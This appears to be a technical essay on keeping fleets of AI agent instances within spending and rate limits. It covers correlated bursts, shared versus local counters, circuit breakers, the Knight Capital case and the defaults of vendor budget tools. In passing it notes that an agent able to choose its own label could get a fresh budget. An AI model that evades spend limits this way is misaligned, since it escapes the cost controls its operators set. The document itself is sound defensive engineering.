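Suppose each of 200 instances has a 1% chance of making a payment in any sync interval. The average is 200 × 0.01 = 2 payments per interval. If the instances act independently, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1.4, and ten or more instances pay in only one interval in 25,000.

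Now suppose that their decisions are correlated. The pairwise correlation ρ is 0 if one instance's payment says nothing about another's, and 1 if either all instances pay or none does. The average stays at 2, but the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, becomes

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ],

where *N* is the number of instances and *p* is each one's chance of acting. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive this formula for AI agents that compete for a limited resource. Each instance adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance on its own account, and another ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for each of the other 199 instances. Even a weak correlation therefore has a large effect:

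| Pairwise correlation | Average payments | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.9 |

A correlation of 0.2 can come from different patterns. In one, a trigger occurs in about one interval in 21 and gives each instance a 21% chance of paying, so a burst contains about 42 payments. No instance pays at any other time. In another, all 200 instances pay in about one interval in 500, and each has a 0.8% chance of paying in the other intervals. Both patterns average 2 payments per interval, with a standard deviation of 9.0. But if each payment is $400, a burst costs about $16,800 in the first pattern and $80,000 in the second. A company therefore needs to know how large its bursts can get as well as how strong the correlation is.

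A safety margin that assumes instances act independently would be far too small. Three standard deviations above the average is about 6 payments ($2,500) for independent instances, but 29 payments ($11,600) at a correlation of 0.2. The larger figure exceeds the whole $10,000 limit and still doesn't cover either kind of burst.

A larger fleet doesn't smooth out the bursts either when its instances' actions are correlated. With independent instances, the standard deviation falls from 70% of the average for 200 instances to 7% for 20,000. At a correlation of 0.2, it is about 4.5 times the average for both fleet sizes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of lower limit on variability for trading agents. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and examined the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and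 true value didn't explain. Averaging over more models could reduce the variance of that part from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010.

### Local limits that assume independent arrivals

Some rate limiters explicitly rely on independence. LaunchDarkly, which provides a service for switching software features on and off, limits one of its data pipelines without sharing counts between the pipeline's parts. The pipeline has a fixed number of these parallel parts, called shards, and each handles some of the traffic. If LaunchDarkly enforced a limit of 1,000 requests a second over ten shards by allowing each shard 100, random variation would often send a shard slightly more than 100, and that shard would refuse requests even though the total was within the limit.

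LaunchDarkly therefore raises each shard's limit by an amount calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a fixed time. If a shard receives 100 requests a second on average, it receives 117 or fewer in at least 95% of seconds. Each shard accepts up to 117, so a customer who stays within the limit rarely has requests refused. Together, the ten shards can accept 1,170 requests a second, which is 17% over the limit.

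The method works less well for small limits. With a limit of 10 requests a second spread across ten shards, each shard should receive about one request a second, but the same calculation sets its limit at 3, so the shards together can accept up to 30.

The local limit of 117 also depends on traffic spreading randomly across the shards. Suppose a company applies the method to ten gateway machines, and a scheduler starts a large batch of agents that all connect through two of them. If the batch sends 1,000 requests in a second, the two machines accept 234 and refuse 766, even though the fleet's limit is 1,000. The company could raise the local limits, but then the total could exceed the fleet's limit by more. If clustering made each machine's traffic vary four times as much, the local limit would have to be about 166, and the ten machines together could accept 1,660 requests per second. It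 is better to send each request to a random machine, whichever instance or job it comes from.

### How similarly copies of one model act

The correlation of 0.2 was an assumption. Much of the research on correlation between language models concerns shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

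Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences in how models write can predict shared errors. They compared 38 models on open-ended prompts and then on ten benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed more in structure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. When they chose groups of five models for this diversity and let them vote, the groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

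Coding agents also share faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, collected 48 programs that coding agents had written from one specification, each with a different combination of agent software, model and programming language. They ran the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake.

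These three studies measure errors shared by different models or programs, not whether identical copies take the same action at the same moment. Models that make the same errors can still make payments hours apart.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, come closer, because they did compare identical copies. They put 12 open questions, such as "name any city", to 16 models and 301 people, and collected 28,800 answers from the models. Each person or model had one of three instructions:

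| Instruction | Two copies of one model agreed | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other's answer | 72% | 31% |
| Give a different answer from the other | 27% | 4% |

The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. Agreement under the last instruction ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement, but not to the human level. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so the figures describe models that are now a year or more old. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a benchmark, reports a similar weakness. Copies of a model generally coordinated well when they had to match, but several open-weight models did worse than the game-theoretic baseline when they had to differ.

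The most direct measurement comes from *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), in which 11 agents played a repeated game. In each round, the agents simultaneously chose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side won. They could see which sides had won the last three rounds but couldn't communicate. Each agent ran either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The choices of the Pro copies had a pairwise correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 in mixed groups and 0.16 when all 11 agents ran Pro. The correlation was close to zero for the Flash-Lite copies.

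With 11 agents and a correlation of 0.16, the formula gives a variance 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times as large as for independent choices. The measured figure was 2.59, but this match follows from the arithmetic and isn't separate evidence. The measurement does show that a correlation of 0.2 is realistic for one current model in one setting. Chong and colleagues call the experiment a pilot, with one prompt and one to three runs per condition. The same correlation may not apply to a purchasing fleet, because the choice between A and B is roughly even, whereas a payment in a given five seconds is rare.

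Copies can overload a resource even without much correlation if a shared prompt makes each one act more often. Mori and Johnson had three agents repeatedly decide whether to draw on a supply that could serve only one. When the prompt described all three as optimists, they overloaded the supply in 89% of rounds. With a cautious prompt, they did so in 25% of rounds, about the same as agents each acting at random one time in three. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, but each agent tried to use the supply nearly every time. In the fleet example, a prompt like the optimists' would raise the average itself above 2.

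When a burst has a known trigger, the most useful number is the share of copies that respond to it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured this share for a false headline by showing three models a market snapshot, a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. Two models decided to sell in every case and the third in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. In a fleet of 200 instances, a document with that effect would make between 154 and 200 act, depending on the model.

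Copies don't follow identical paths, though. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes 8,000 runs in which four models each repeated the same tasks on identical inputs. The models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per task. This variation changes the order and timing of actions, which may spread a burst over several seconds. It reduces the total only if some copies never take the action that counts against the budget.

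None of these experiments had hundreds of live copies calling real tools under one limit. A company can estimate the correlation in its own fleet from the gateway's log. It counts the actions in each interval, calculates the variance of those counts, divides by *Np*(1 − *p*), subtracts 1 and divides by *N* − 1. If 200 instances together average 2 payments per interval with a variance of 20, the correlation is about 0.05. Predictable changes, such as busy mornings, will raise this estimate, and a month of logs can miss a trigger that occurs once a year.

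### Knight Capital's missing threshold

The most expensive bursts so far have come from ordinary software. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. On August 1, 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, the router began sending out millions of its own. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

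That is about 1,500 trades a second and 19,000 for each customer order. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each trade would probably have stopped few of them. Knight lost more than $460 million because of the trades' combined size.

Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician hadn't copied new code to one of the router's servers, and that nobody checked. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. But Knight had moved the feature that counted the filled quantity and had never retested the code.

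The SEC also found that Knight hadn't linked its accounts to a capital threshold for the whole firm, so no control blocked new orders when the firm's combined position grew too large. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

One server caused the burst, so the case isn't evidence that copies act together. But it closely resembles a fleet without a fleet-wide limit, because the count inside the router failed and there was no independent count of the total as a backup.

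### Choosing the sync interval

A company that counts locally can use a simple model to weigh the cost of frequent exchanges against the overshoot. Suppose that

- *N* instances each exchange counts every *s* seconds, at a cost of *c* dollars per exchange;
- bursts occur φ times a second on average;
- in a burst, each instance takes *r* actions a second;
- each action over the limit does *h* dollars of harm.

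The exchanges cost *Nc*/*s* dollars a second. By the overshoot formula for local counts, a burst produces about (*N* − 1)*rs* excess actions. The expected cost per second is therefore

*Nc*/*s* + φ*h*(*N* − 1)*rs*.

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

*s* ≈ √(*c*/(φ*hr*)).

The number of instances almost disappears from the result, because a larger fleet increases both terms in nearly the same proportion. The table assumes 200 instances, a millionth of a dollar per exchange, one burst a month and one action a second per instance:

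| Harm per excess action | Best interval | Reports from the fleet | Excess actions per burst | Total cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.2 s | about 880 a second | 45 | about $4,500 |
| $1 | 1.6 s | about 120 a second | 320 | about $640 |
| $0.01 | 16 s | about 12 a second | 3,200 | about $64 |

These figures are illustrative, and the first row is a reason not to count locally. Each instance would report more than four times for every action it takes. If the gateway checked each action against an exact counter instead, it would make at most 200 checks a second and allow no excess.

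If every message costs the same, exact checks are cheaper whenever the best interval is shorter than the time an instance takes for two actions. In this example, that happens when an excess action does more than about $0.65 of harm. The comparison ignores the delay that each check adds, but it also assumes that the instances act every second all month. If they are mostly idle, exact checks are cheaper even when an excess action does much less harm, since even the $64 in the last row would pay for 64 million checks.

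The model also assumes that a burst lasts longer than the sync interval, which is true of a retry loop because it goes on until something stops it. But if a schedule makes all 200 instances pay once within the same tenth of a second, all 200 payments go through before the next exchange, whether it comes after 0.2 seconds or 16. Shortening the interval hardly helps against such a burst, and there is a limit to how short it can be, because a message between Frankfurt and Virginia takes at least 32 milliseconds each way.

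The burst frequency is the hardest number to estimate, since most fleets haven't run for long. The best interval varies with the inverse square root of that frequency, so if bursts are 100 times rarer than the company thinks, the best interval is only ten times longer than the one it calculated. Bursts that end well below the limit shouldn't count, because they cause no excess.

Harm per action is seldom constant either, since a single email that puts the company's domain on a blocklist may stop all its mail. The model also minimises average cost, but a company that couldn't survive one very bad burst needs a limit that holds every time. The formula is most useful for cheap, fast actions such as database reads, where a few thousand extra would only be a nuisance.

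### Limiting what a burst can do

A cap on actions in flight limits how many actions the fleet can have under way at once. If the gateway charges the budget only after each purchase, 200 simultaneous $400 purchases can leave $80,000 uncounted. Allowing only 20 purchases at a time reduces that to at most $8,000. The cap doesn't limit total spending, so it works only together with a counter. If each purchase takes half a second, 20 slots still allow 40 purchases, or $16,000, every second.

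The slots need a shared count, unless the company gives each of ten gateway machines two slots of its own. The gateway should also free the slots, because agents are unreliable at this. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated office and computer tasks with other agents. Even the best models failed more than 58% of the closing steps, and they often left shared locks unreleased. If agents had to return their own slots, a few that failed to do so could soon block the whole fleet. The gateway can free a slot after a timeout, provided it keeps the money for an unconfirmed payment reserved.

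Random delays spread out bursts caused by a schedule. If 200 instances are all due to start at nine o'clock, each can wait a random time of up to ten minutes. On average, 1.7 instances then start every five seconds, which gives local counts time to catch up. The average wait is five minutes, which is acceptable for a nightly report but too long for a customer in a support chat.

The delay has to come from ordinary code outside the model. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number and told it that it could use the number however it liked. The correlation between the Pro copies fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but hardly changed in groups with three. Few choices followed the number in the obvious way. Mori and Johnson likewise recommend having the model set the policy, such as how often to act, and a random process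 outside it make each choice.

A delay spreads out a burst but doesn't reduce its total. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the agents decided at staggered times over four minutes, using selling probabilities the researchers had measured in the three models. After the false headline, 200 agents still drove the price down by at least 5% in 92% of runs with one of the models, and every run with 300 or more agents crashed. The other traders couldn't absorb the sales in four minutes. Similarly, if a misleading notice makes 200 instances each place a $400 order, the orders total $80,000 whether they arrive within one second or over ten minutes.

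The company can also remove one common cause by not showing agents what the others are doing. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how often others had recommended each song, they followed the crowd, generally much more than people do. A purchasing agent that can see how many other instances have chosen a supplier might do the same.

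Staged updates limit the bursts that a faulty prompt or model causes. The company gives the new version to two instances, then to 20, and to all 200 only after each group has run normally for a while. A fault that appears in the second stage affects at most a tenth of the fleet. Faults must appear quickly for this to work, because a prompt that first misbehaves at the end of the month will have reached all 200 instances by then. The fleet also runs two versions during the rollout, and Knight's losses began with a server that an update had missed. The gateway should therefore record which version each instance runs and refuse requests from any that should have been updated but weren't.

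Running several different models is a more permanent way to do the same thing, but it helps only partly. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, agreement on a freely chosen answer was 58% between copies of one model and averaged 36% across all pairs of models, still well above the 14% between people. The company also has to test every prompt on each model.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

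An automatic stop blocks the fleet's actions when its activity looks abnormal. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists such a control, one that halts a system in response to its own aberrant behaviour, among the lessons of the Knight case.

Wang and Saxena tested a stop in their simulated market. It froze all new orders from the agents for ten minutes whenever the price fell by more than three times its normal standard deviation within a minute. With 400 agents, the stop reduced the average fall after the false headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The stop took effect without a model's response, which matters because one round of model reasoning took four minutes.

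The stop also triggered by mistake. In an hour without any shock, trades by 400 agents using one of the models set it off 0.6 times on average, freezing the agents for about six minutes. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced this to 0.2 stops and two minutes an hour. Combined with hard loss limits, the looser threshold still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

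A threshold can also be too loose. The researchers simulated the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks, which begins only when the price has stayed at the edge of a 5% band for 15 seconds. The pause didn't start in any of 300 runs with the false headline.

For a fleet of agents, the stop can use the number of instances that act in one interval. In the example with 200 instances, an average of 2 payments and five-second intervals, independent instances would cause these false stops:

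| Payments in one interval that trigger the stop | False stops |
|---|---|
| 7 (just over three standard deviations above the average) | 74 a day |
| 10 | about 2 every 3 days |
| 13 | about 1 a year |

If each stop lasts ten minutes, the first threshold would stop the fleet for about half the day. The last would almost never stop it by mistake but would still catch a burst of 42 payments. Three standard deviations is a common rule of thumb, but it produces many false alarms when a system makes 17,280 comparisons a day. Real instances aren't fully independent even on a normal day, since invoices tend to arrive together in the morning. The company should therefore base the threshold on its own records and perhaps use a higher one at busy hours.

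The harm from a false stop depends on the work. Pausing supplier payments for ten minutes probably does no harm, but pausing a support fleet for that long may leave hundreds of customers waiting. The company can set a low threshold for stopping payments and a high one for stopping support, or have the first alarm slow the fleet down and only a second one stop it.

The stop should only block actions, not start new ones. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss rule, which automatically sells an agent's shares once they have lost 3% of their value. The first sales lowered the price and triggered the rule for other agents, whose sales lowered the price further. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. A gateway that responded to a burst of orders by making all 200 instances cancel their recent purchases could likewise cause a second burst.

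This kind of stop also triggers only after a burst shows up in the counts. If 42 instances each pay $400 in the same second, $16,800 has left the account before the gateway adds up the payments for that interval, and the stop can block only later payments.

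## What current agent products enforce

Many products that run agents or route their model calls now offer a setting called a budget or a spend limit. Some cap the total for a fleet. Others set a separate limit for each user, agent or session, so the fleet's total limit depends on how many of those there are.

A company can set such a limit in several places. One is a gateway in front of the model provider, as in Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, Cloudflare's *Spend limits* and LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* (2026) and Lens' *Spending Controls* describe similar gateways inside platforms for managing agents. The limit can also be built into the agent program, as in Docker's *Budget* and Pydantic's spend tool. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets* puts it in the data platform where the agents run. Model providers cap use of their own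 APIs, as OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits* explain. Fireblocks, which holds digital currency for companies, limits what agents can pay from those accounts.

The table shows how each product behaves by default, according to its vendor. A dash means that the vendor's documentation doesn't cover the point.

| Product | One pool or copies | When it checks | Reserves the cost | If it can't read the count | What it limits |
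|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps gateway | A copy for each developer | Before each call | No | Allows the call | Model spending |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | One pool, unless the customer splits it | Before each call | No | – | Model spending |
| LiteLLM | One pool for the gateway, each team or each key | Before each call | Yes | Usually allows the call | Model spending, request rates |
| Redpanda | A copy for each named agent | Before each call | – | Allows the call | Model spending |
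| Lens | One pool for the organisation, each team and each agent | Before each call | – | Allows the call | Model spending |
| Docker Agent | One pool for each session | Between turns | No | – | Model spending, tokens, working time |
| Pydantic AI | One for each process, or one pool with Redis | Before each call | No | Refuses the call | Model spending, tokens |
| Snowflake | One pool for each tagged group of users | Periodically, up to eight hours late | No | – | Agent credits |
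| OpenAI API | One pool for the organisation, each project or each key | Before each call, with a lag | – | – | Model spending |
| Anthropic API | One pool for the organisation or each workspace | Before each call | – | – | Model spending |
| Fireblocks | Usually a separate account for each agent | Before each payment | – | – | Payments |

### Anthropic's gateway for developers

The Claude apps gateway sends all of a company's requests to the model provider under one shared credential, so the provider's bill usually doesn't show which developer spent what. Anthropic warns that without further limits, one runaway fleet could use up everything the company has committed to spend, which the gateway's caps are meant to prevent.

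An administrator can set a spending cap for one developer, a group or the whole organisation. The organisation cap is a default that each developer inherits, not a shared pool. With the $500 monthly cap in Anthropic's first example, a company with 200 developers can spend $100,000 a month. A group cap also applies to each member separately. A developer's own cap replaces both, and if a developer belongs to several groups, the lowest group cap applies.

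The gateway handles each model call in four steps:

1. It looks up the developer's caps and recorded spending in one query to a Postgres database.
2. If the developer is over any daily, weekly or monthly cap, it refuses the call and tells the client not to retry.
3. Otherwise, it forwards the call to the provider.
4. After the response, it calculates the cost from the token counts and adds it to the developer's counters.

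All the instances that one developer starts count against the same cap, but the gateway reserves nothing between steps 1 and 4. Every call that starts before the counter passes the cap will go through. If *n* calls are in progress when the recorded total is just below a cap *C*, and each costs at most *m*, the developer can spend almost

*C* + *n* × *m*.

Suppose a contractor has a $100 daily cap, another of Anthropic's examples, and runs 200 instances, each with a call in progress that has 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the rates the gateway also uses for models it doesn't recognise, each call costs $0.50. The calls in progress add $100, so the contractor can spend nearly $200.

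If the calls go to Anthropic's own API, its rate limits cap this excess. On Scale, the largest standard tier, Anthropic allows an organisation 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. The 200 calls in the example use exactly that much. At the same prices, a fleet can spend about $100 a minute on this model, so calls that each take ten minutes could leave about $1,000 unrecorded. The maximum is higher for a fleet that uses several models, because most have their own limits. Input read from Anthropic's cache also raises the maximum, because it costs money but doesn't count toward the input limit.

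If the database query takes more than two seconds or the database is down, the gateway logs a warning and lets the call through. An administrator can make the gateway block the call instead with the `fail_closed_on_error` setting. The gateway then returns the same error type as when the cap has been reached, and only the message, "spend limit unavailable", shows that some budget may remain.

The gateway has no setting to limit the total across all developers, so a company needs a second limit, which it can set at the provider on the shared credential's account.

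Other Anthropic products differ in what a limit covers. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes one monthly pool shared by the whole organisation in Claude Tag, an assistant that works in Slack channels, and administrators can add a limit for each channel. For Claude Enterprise, *Spend Limits API* describes a group limit as a default for each member, "not a pooled group budget".

### Who shares a budget elsewhere

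Lens comes closest to the fleet-wide limit described in the earlier examples. Its documentation describes monthly limits of $5,000 for an organisation, $1,000 for a team and $100 for an agent. When the organisation's total reaches $5,000, every agent stops, even those that have spent little. But the limits apply only to agents that Lens manages and that use its gateway. Providers bill directly for model use by desktop AI tools and outside agents, so Lens can't count that spending.

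In Cloudflare's gateway, the customer's rule determines who shares a budget. A rule without conditions creates one shared budget, and a rule that splits by an `agent_id` label gives each agent its own. The customer's software attaches the label to each request, and an agent that can choose its own label can get a fresh budget by changing it. Cloudflare avoids this problem for users who sign in through its access service by adding their identity itself.

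Redpanda's default budget applies separately to each agent, meaning each name registered with the platform rather than each running instance. Redpanda adds up spending by name, so 200 instances running under one name should share one budget. If each instance has its own name, each gets the full default, and registering more agents raises the total budget. The default doesn't cover people who call the gateway directly.

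A budget in Docker Agent covers one session and all the subagents it starts, so a session can't multiply its budget by starting more subagents. But Docker Agent gives each new session a new budget, so nothing limits what many sessions spend together. A session can also exceed its own budget, because Docker Agent checks spending only between turns.

By default, Pydantic's tool tracks spending separately in each process. If ten worker processes each have a $100 daily budget, together they can spend $1,000 a day. To make them share one $100 budget, the programmer has to connect them to a counter in Redis. Pydantic has changed the names its tool uses for these counters, so while a company is upgrading its workers one by one, the old workers' counts don't include what the new ones have spent.

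Snowflake lets a group share one budget, such as 500 credits a month for the finance department. The administrator tags each user and writes a small program that revokes the group's access when the budget runs out. Snowflake checks budgets periodically and may take up to eight hours to act after a group exceeds its budget, or two hours with a faster option. If 200 instances each started a $0.30 call every five seconds, they would spend $86,400 in two hours and about $346,000 in eight. Snowflake recommends an alert at 80% of the budget. The alert helps when spending grows slowly, but not when agents are stuck in a loop, because Snowflake tests the 80% threshold in the same periodic check.

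### Reservation in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is the only product in the table whose documentation describes reserving the cost of a model call before making it. It settles each reservation after the response. If a request has no output limit, LiteLLM reserves enough for the maximum output configured for the model, which can be much more than the call costs.

LiteLLM's reservations don't protect the budget from some calls. A batch job arrives as a reference to a file of prompts, so LiteLLM can't estimate its cost. It releases the reservation soon after the job is submitted and records the cost when the job ends. It also can't reserve budget for services without a token price, such as some image and audio models. An operator can switch reservation off if old reservations are blocking new calls, but LiteLLM warns that simultaneous calls can then exceed the budget.

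LiteLLM has separate limits for individual agents, for example $5 and 25 steps per session. Each new session gets its own allowance, so the operator also needs a budget for the team or the whole gateway to cap the fleet's total spending.

Fallback rules can weaken a limit on a single model. Cloudflare lets customers redirect calls to a cheaper model once the first model's budget is spent. The fleet then keeps spending money, so the customer needs another limit that covers all models together. LiteLLM skips budget checks for models with a price of zero. This is useful for free models, but a company that enters zero for a model running on hardware it rents has no budget limit on that model's use.

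### Default behaviour when the count is missing

Like Anthropic's gateway, Redpanda and Lens let calls through when they can't read the budget. Pydantic's tool refuses the call instead. If it can read the budget but can't record the call's cost afterwards, it stops the run with an error, although the provider has already charged for the answer.

What LiteLLM does depends on which part has failed:

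- **No database.** If an operator sets a budget for the whole gateway but connects no database, LiteLLM logs a warning at startup and never enforces the budget.
- **An old counter.** If Redis restarts from an old copy, the count can be too low, and agents may spend past the budget until LiteLLM corrects it.
- **No connection to Redis.** Each LiteLLM server enforces request rates separately, so ten servers can allow ten times the limit.

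LiteLLM has two settings that make it fail closed, one for budgets and one for request rates. With the budget setting on, it checks spending against the database as well as Redis, and refuses calls if it can't verify the total in either. The error code differs from the one for a rate limit, so an agent can tell that the counter is down.

### Limits at the model provider

A provider's own limit covers every call on an account, including calls that bypass the company's gateway. OpenAI offers monthly spend alerts and monthly hard limits. The administrator has to turn on the hard limit separately after entering an amount. The hard limit can cover the organisation or one project, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a limit for a single API key. OpenAI says enforcement isn't instantaneous and spending can slightly exceed the limit, but it gives no figure for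 the delay or the excess.

These controls have changed over time. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer passed on a report that the monthly budget limit had become a notification without any announcement. The customer's team planned to build its own monitor to restrict a project's access to models once the project reached its budget.

Anthropic caps each organisation's API spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, depending on its tier. Customers on custom contracts have no such cap. An organisation can set a lower limit for itself and for each workspace, a subdivision with its own keys. Workspace limits may add up to more than the organisation's limit, but the organisation's limit still applies. Customers can't set a spend limit on the default workspace.

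Both providers' spend limits are monthly, so they are poor substitutes for a daily limit. A fleet spending $100 a minute would take about 33 hours to reach Anthropic's $200,000 cap. When an organisation reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic returns the same error type as for a brief rate limit, but with a different detailed code. An agent that checks only the type may keep retrying until the end of the month.

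### Payments, messages and records

Every product in the table except Fireblocks limits the cost of running agents or a closely related quantity such as tokens or requests. None of them counts emails or distinct customer records, so the company has to enforce those limits at the mail server and the database.

Fireblocks limits the payments themselves. Its customers give each agent its own vault (an account) and login. The agent never holds the keys that authorise payments, so it must ask Fireblocks to sign each one. Fireblocks can refuse a payment that is too large, goes to an unapproved recipient or would exceed an hourly or daily limit. It can also require a person's approval for large amounts. These rules hold even if an attacker controls the machine the agent runs on.

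An agent can't spend more than its vault's balance. Separate vaults therefore divide the fleet's budget in advance and, like any fixed split, can leave money in vaults that don't need it. Fireblocks recommends small balances with scheduled top-ups, and those top-ups also have to count toward the fleet's limit.

A team's agents can also share one vault and draw on a single balance. The agent software checks that balance before it requests a signature, so two agents could both pass the check before either payment goes through. If the balance can't cover both payments, the second transfer should fail, which keeps the company within its limit but may leave a seller unpaid.

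### What companies use and what researchers have tested

Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 companies, published in August. It asked how they control what their agents spend:

| Main method | Companies |
|---|---|
| Budget caps or throttling built into the agent platform | 30% |
| A gateway they built themselves | 25% |
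| Sending heavy work to cheaper models | about 25% |
| Only monitoring after the fact, such as logs | 21% |

The companies in the last group can't stop a runaway agent's spending in real time. Company size made little difference. 18% of companies with at least 10,000 employees were in this group, compared with 23% of smaller ones. The 21% of companies in this group amounts to only about 22 companies, so the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way even if the sample were random.

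The share of companies without a fleet-wide hard limit is probably higher than 21%. Sending work to cheaper models lowers the cost of each call but doesn't cap the total, and a platform's built-in caps may apply to each user separately. Most of the companies (85%) also used two or more tools to run their agents, and a budget set in one tool usually doesn't cover what agents spend through another.

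Nearly all the information in this comparison comes from the vendors, and few of these products appear in published independent tests. Khan measured overruns with LiteLLM for *Token Budgets*, but those results may be out of date because LiteLLM now reserves the cost by default. Peng and Wu tested two governance toolkits on simulated purchases, but neither toolkit is in the table.

Budget enforcement can also fail when its documentation is correct. LiteLLM's *v1.84.4* describes a bug in the program that resets budgets at the end of each period. The program silently failed for every key created in the web interface, which briefly let calls bypass their budgets.

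An operator can check a product's main claims with a few dollars and a test account:

1. Set a cap of $1 for the organisation and spend it as one user. If a second user can still make calls, the cap is a copy.
2. Reset the count and start 50 calls of about $0.10 from one user at the same moment. If the provider's usage report later shows close to $5, the product doesn't reserve the cost.
3. Disconnect the database or Redis and make another call. If it goes through, the product fails open.
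4. Restart the store and compare its count with the provider's report. Any missing amount is money that the fleet could spend again.
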